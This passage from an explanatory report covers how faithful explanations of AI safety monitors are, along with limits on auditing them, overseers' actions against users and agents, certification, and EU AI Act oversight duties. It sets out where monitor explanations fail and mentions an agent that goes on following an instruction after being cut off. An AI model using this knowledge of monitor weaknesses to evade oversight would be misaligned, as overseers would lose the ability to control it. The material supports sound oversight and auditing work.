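A complete method must give h an importance of 1 in all three monitors, because the logit differs from the baseline by 1 and h is the only feature. The engineer can't tell from this value whether raising h would raise the logit, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to a test that uses importance values to choose between two possible behaviours of a model near some input. Specificity is the test's lowest chance of being right about any model with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest chance for any model with the second. They prove that

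specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for both. The proof requires that the feature vary continuously, that the baseline include values away from the input, and that the models be flexible enough to represent functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks usually are.

A worst-case proof doesn't show whether trained networks behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no better than guessing on images.

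The theorem doesn't apply to a linear probe's dependence on its activations, because the exact shares of the logit describe a linear model correctly. The probe's dependence on words passes through the language model, which isn't linear. But Bilodeau and colleagues extend their argument only to features with more than a few values, so it doesn't cover words that are simply present or absent. Mask optimization also falls outside the theorem, since masks are not generally complete and linear, but Bilodeau and colleagues add that there is still no mathematical account of when learned masks are reliable.

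In response, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a more pessimistic result about single features. Their importance values fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, though values for whole groups can succeed. A value for "breach" and "exploited" together would correctly describe what happens when both words disappear, but an engineer could not learn from it whether either word alone is enough. The paper's criticism that Bilodeau and colleagues give no clear suggestions on where to go next is slightly unfair.

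They do suggest running the model many times. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, they change the feature at random n times, by up to δ, and report a dependence if the output ever moves by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm about a feature with no effect. If L is the fastest rate at which the output can change, the chance of detecting a real dependence is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

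For example, when 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs give a 90% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs in one example with ten pixels.

An engineer repairing a probe can run a simpler test by replacing the company names in a few hundred prompts and counting how often the verdict changes. If repeated searches highlight different words, the engineer can test each of them. An average across prompts is the right measure here because the repair will affect all prompts with company names.

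### Acting against a user or a system

Blocking an account affects one person, so explanations that are faithful on average give little protection against a mistake. The highlights on that person's request should be sufficient and necessary for the flag, and should change little when someone repeats the search. Even then, they explain only why the monitor raised the flag.

Suspicious highlights are weak evidence of an attack. With masks that are faithful 90% of the time, 95% of the 50 real attacks among the 1,000 flags have suspicious highlights, or 47.5 flags. Suppose 15% of the 950 harmless flags have them too, or 142.5 flags. A company that blocked every user whose flag had suspicious highlights would then be wrong three times out of four. Better masks might not help much, because a faithful mask on the Equifax request could also highlight "exploited". The overseer needs evidence from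 outside the monitor, such as the user's other requests.

Actions against an AI system are sometimes easier to test in advance. Before cutting a connection between two agents, the overseer can delete it from the monitor's graph and check whether the flag clears. But a cleared flag shows only that the monitor would stop flagging the activity, and an agent may still follow an instruction it has already received. Since a pause is easy to reverse, the overseer could reasonably pause an agent on weaker evidence than a permanent ban requires.

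### Certifying a monitor

A certifier has to judge explanations for cases nobody has seen yet, often from a supplier that wants to be certified. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, argue that an average is the wrong measure for this. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the input. The local loss is the share of inputs in that region on which the rule and the model disagree. They measure the share of explanations whose local loss is at least a chosen threshold γ.

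Suppose one supplier's explanations are completely wrong for 5% of flags and perfect for the rest, while another's have a local loss of 5% everywhere. Both have an average loss of 5%. With the threshold γ set at 10%, 5% of the first supplier's explanations are bad and none of the second's are. A certifier who worries about missed attacks should prefer the second supplier, and should also count bad explanations separately for each kind of attack.

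Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg then ask whether an outsider could estimate this share from a random sample of inputs, given the model's decision and explanation for each. They prove that every auditing method will, for some model and explainer, give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time unless the sample is larger than roughly 1/λ, where λ is the share of all inputs that fall in the smallest region.

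Suppose an explanation implies that the monitor flags every prompt containing both "breach" and "exploited". If one prompt in a million contains both words, a sample of a million prompts will contain about one on which to check the claim. An auditor needs far more than one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a sample of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

is enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold and ε₂ the permitted error in the estimated share. With γ at 20%, ε₁ at 10% and λ at one in a million, the second term is 2.5 billion prompts.

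Regions can be much smaller than that when inputs have many dimensions. In one of their examples, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 20, that is less than one input in a billion.

Optimized masks are even harder to audit from logs alone. Checking one requires the monitor's output on a prompt full of blanks. Ordinary traffic doesn't contain such prompts, so a larger sample wouldn't help, but an auditor who can run the monitor can check the mask in a single run. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that users can't verify explanations from outside and that auditors need more access to the model. Their proof concerns the worst case, and their framework doesn't cover Shapley values. They also consider passing such an audit necessary but not sufficient for trust.

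A certifier with access to the monitor can train copies of it on planted cues, run the Extension Sufficiency Test, and look for related inputs on which the explanations predict the wrong verdict. The certificate should name the version of the monitored model, because updating that model can change both the monitor's scores and the reasons for them.

A certificate also needs to show what the tests have left open. Li and colleagues propose a format for reporting claims about written reasoning, which would also suit claims about masks. For each claim, researchers name the property it concerns and the material they examined, then label every step of the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. One such claim might be that masks let overseers dismiss false alarms safely. Reruns of the monitor might support the first step, that the highlighted cue caused the flag. The next step, that a harmless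 cue means a harmless request, might be only an assumption. If nobody has tested whether overseers interpret the highlights correctly, that step is unsupported, and so is the claim as a whole.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The main oversight and explanation duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment, credit scoring or border control. A probe that screens chatbot prompts for cyberattacks is not obviously in this group, but a monitor inside a recruitment system could help that system comply.

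*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that human oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and robustness, are applied. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also stay aware of automation bias (relying too much on a system's output) and be able to override or stop the system. A mask could count as an interpretation tool, but the article doesn't require one.

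Article 13 concerns transparency towards deployers, the Act's term for companies that use a system. Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, explains that the provider's instructions for use under Article 13 should contain the information a deployer needs to explain a decision.

Article 86 of the Act, as worded in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, gives rights to people affected by decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A list of highlighted words would rarely be enough. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation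 must let people challenge the decision effectively. An unfaithful explanation could be worse than none for that purpose, because a person might use an appeal to dispute a reason that played no part in the decision.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed when Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

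The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to explanation in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, so the right applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. It is less clear how much people can already use this right, because it covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed.

The amendment also gives some auditors the kind of access that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call for. The EU's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to give access to their AI systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent auditors. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires most outside suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs. A company that buys a monitor for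 such a system could use this agreement to secure the right to run its own tests.

Articles 14 and 86 don't specify how faithful an explanation must be or how to test its faithfulness. A technical standard could, but COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary of the changes, reports that the harmonised standards and the Commission's guidelines are still in development. The European Union gives the late standards as one reason for the postponement. In the meantime, a provider that relies on masks has to choose its own interventions, tolerance and tests, and be ready to justify them to a regulator.
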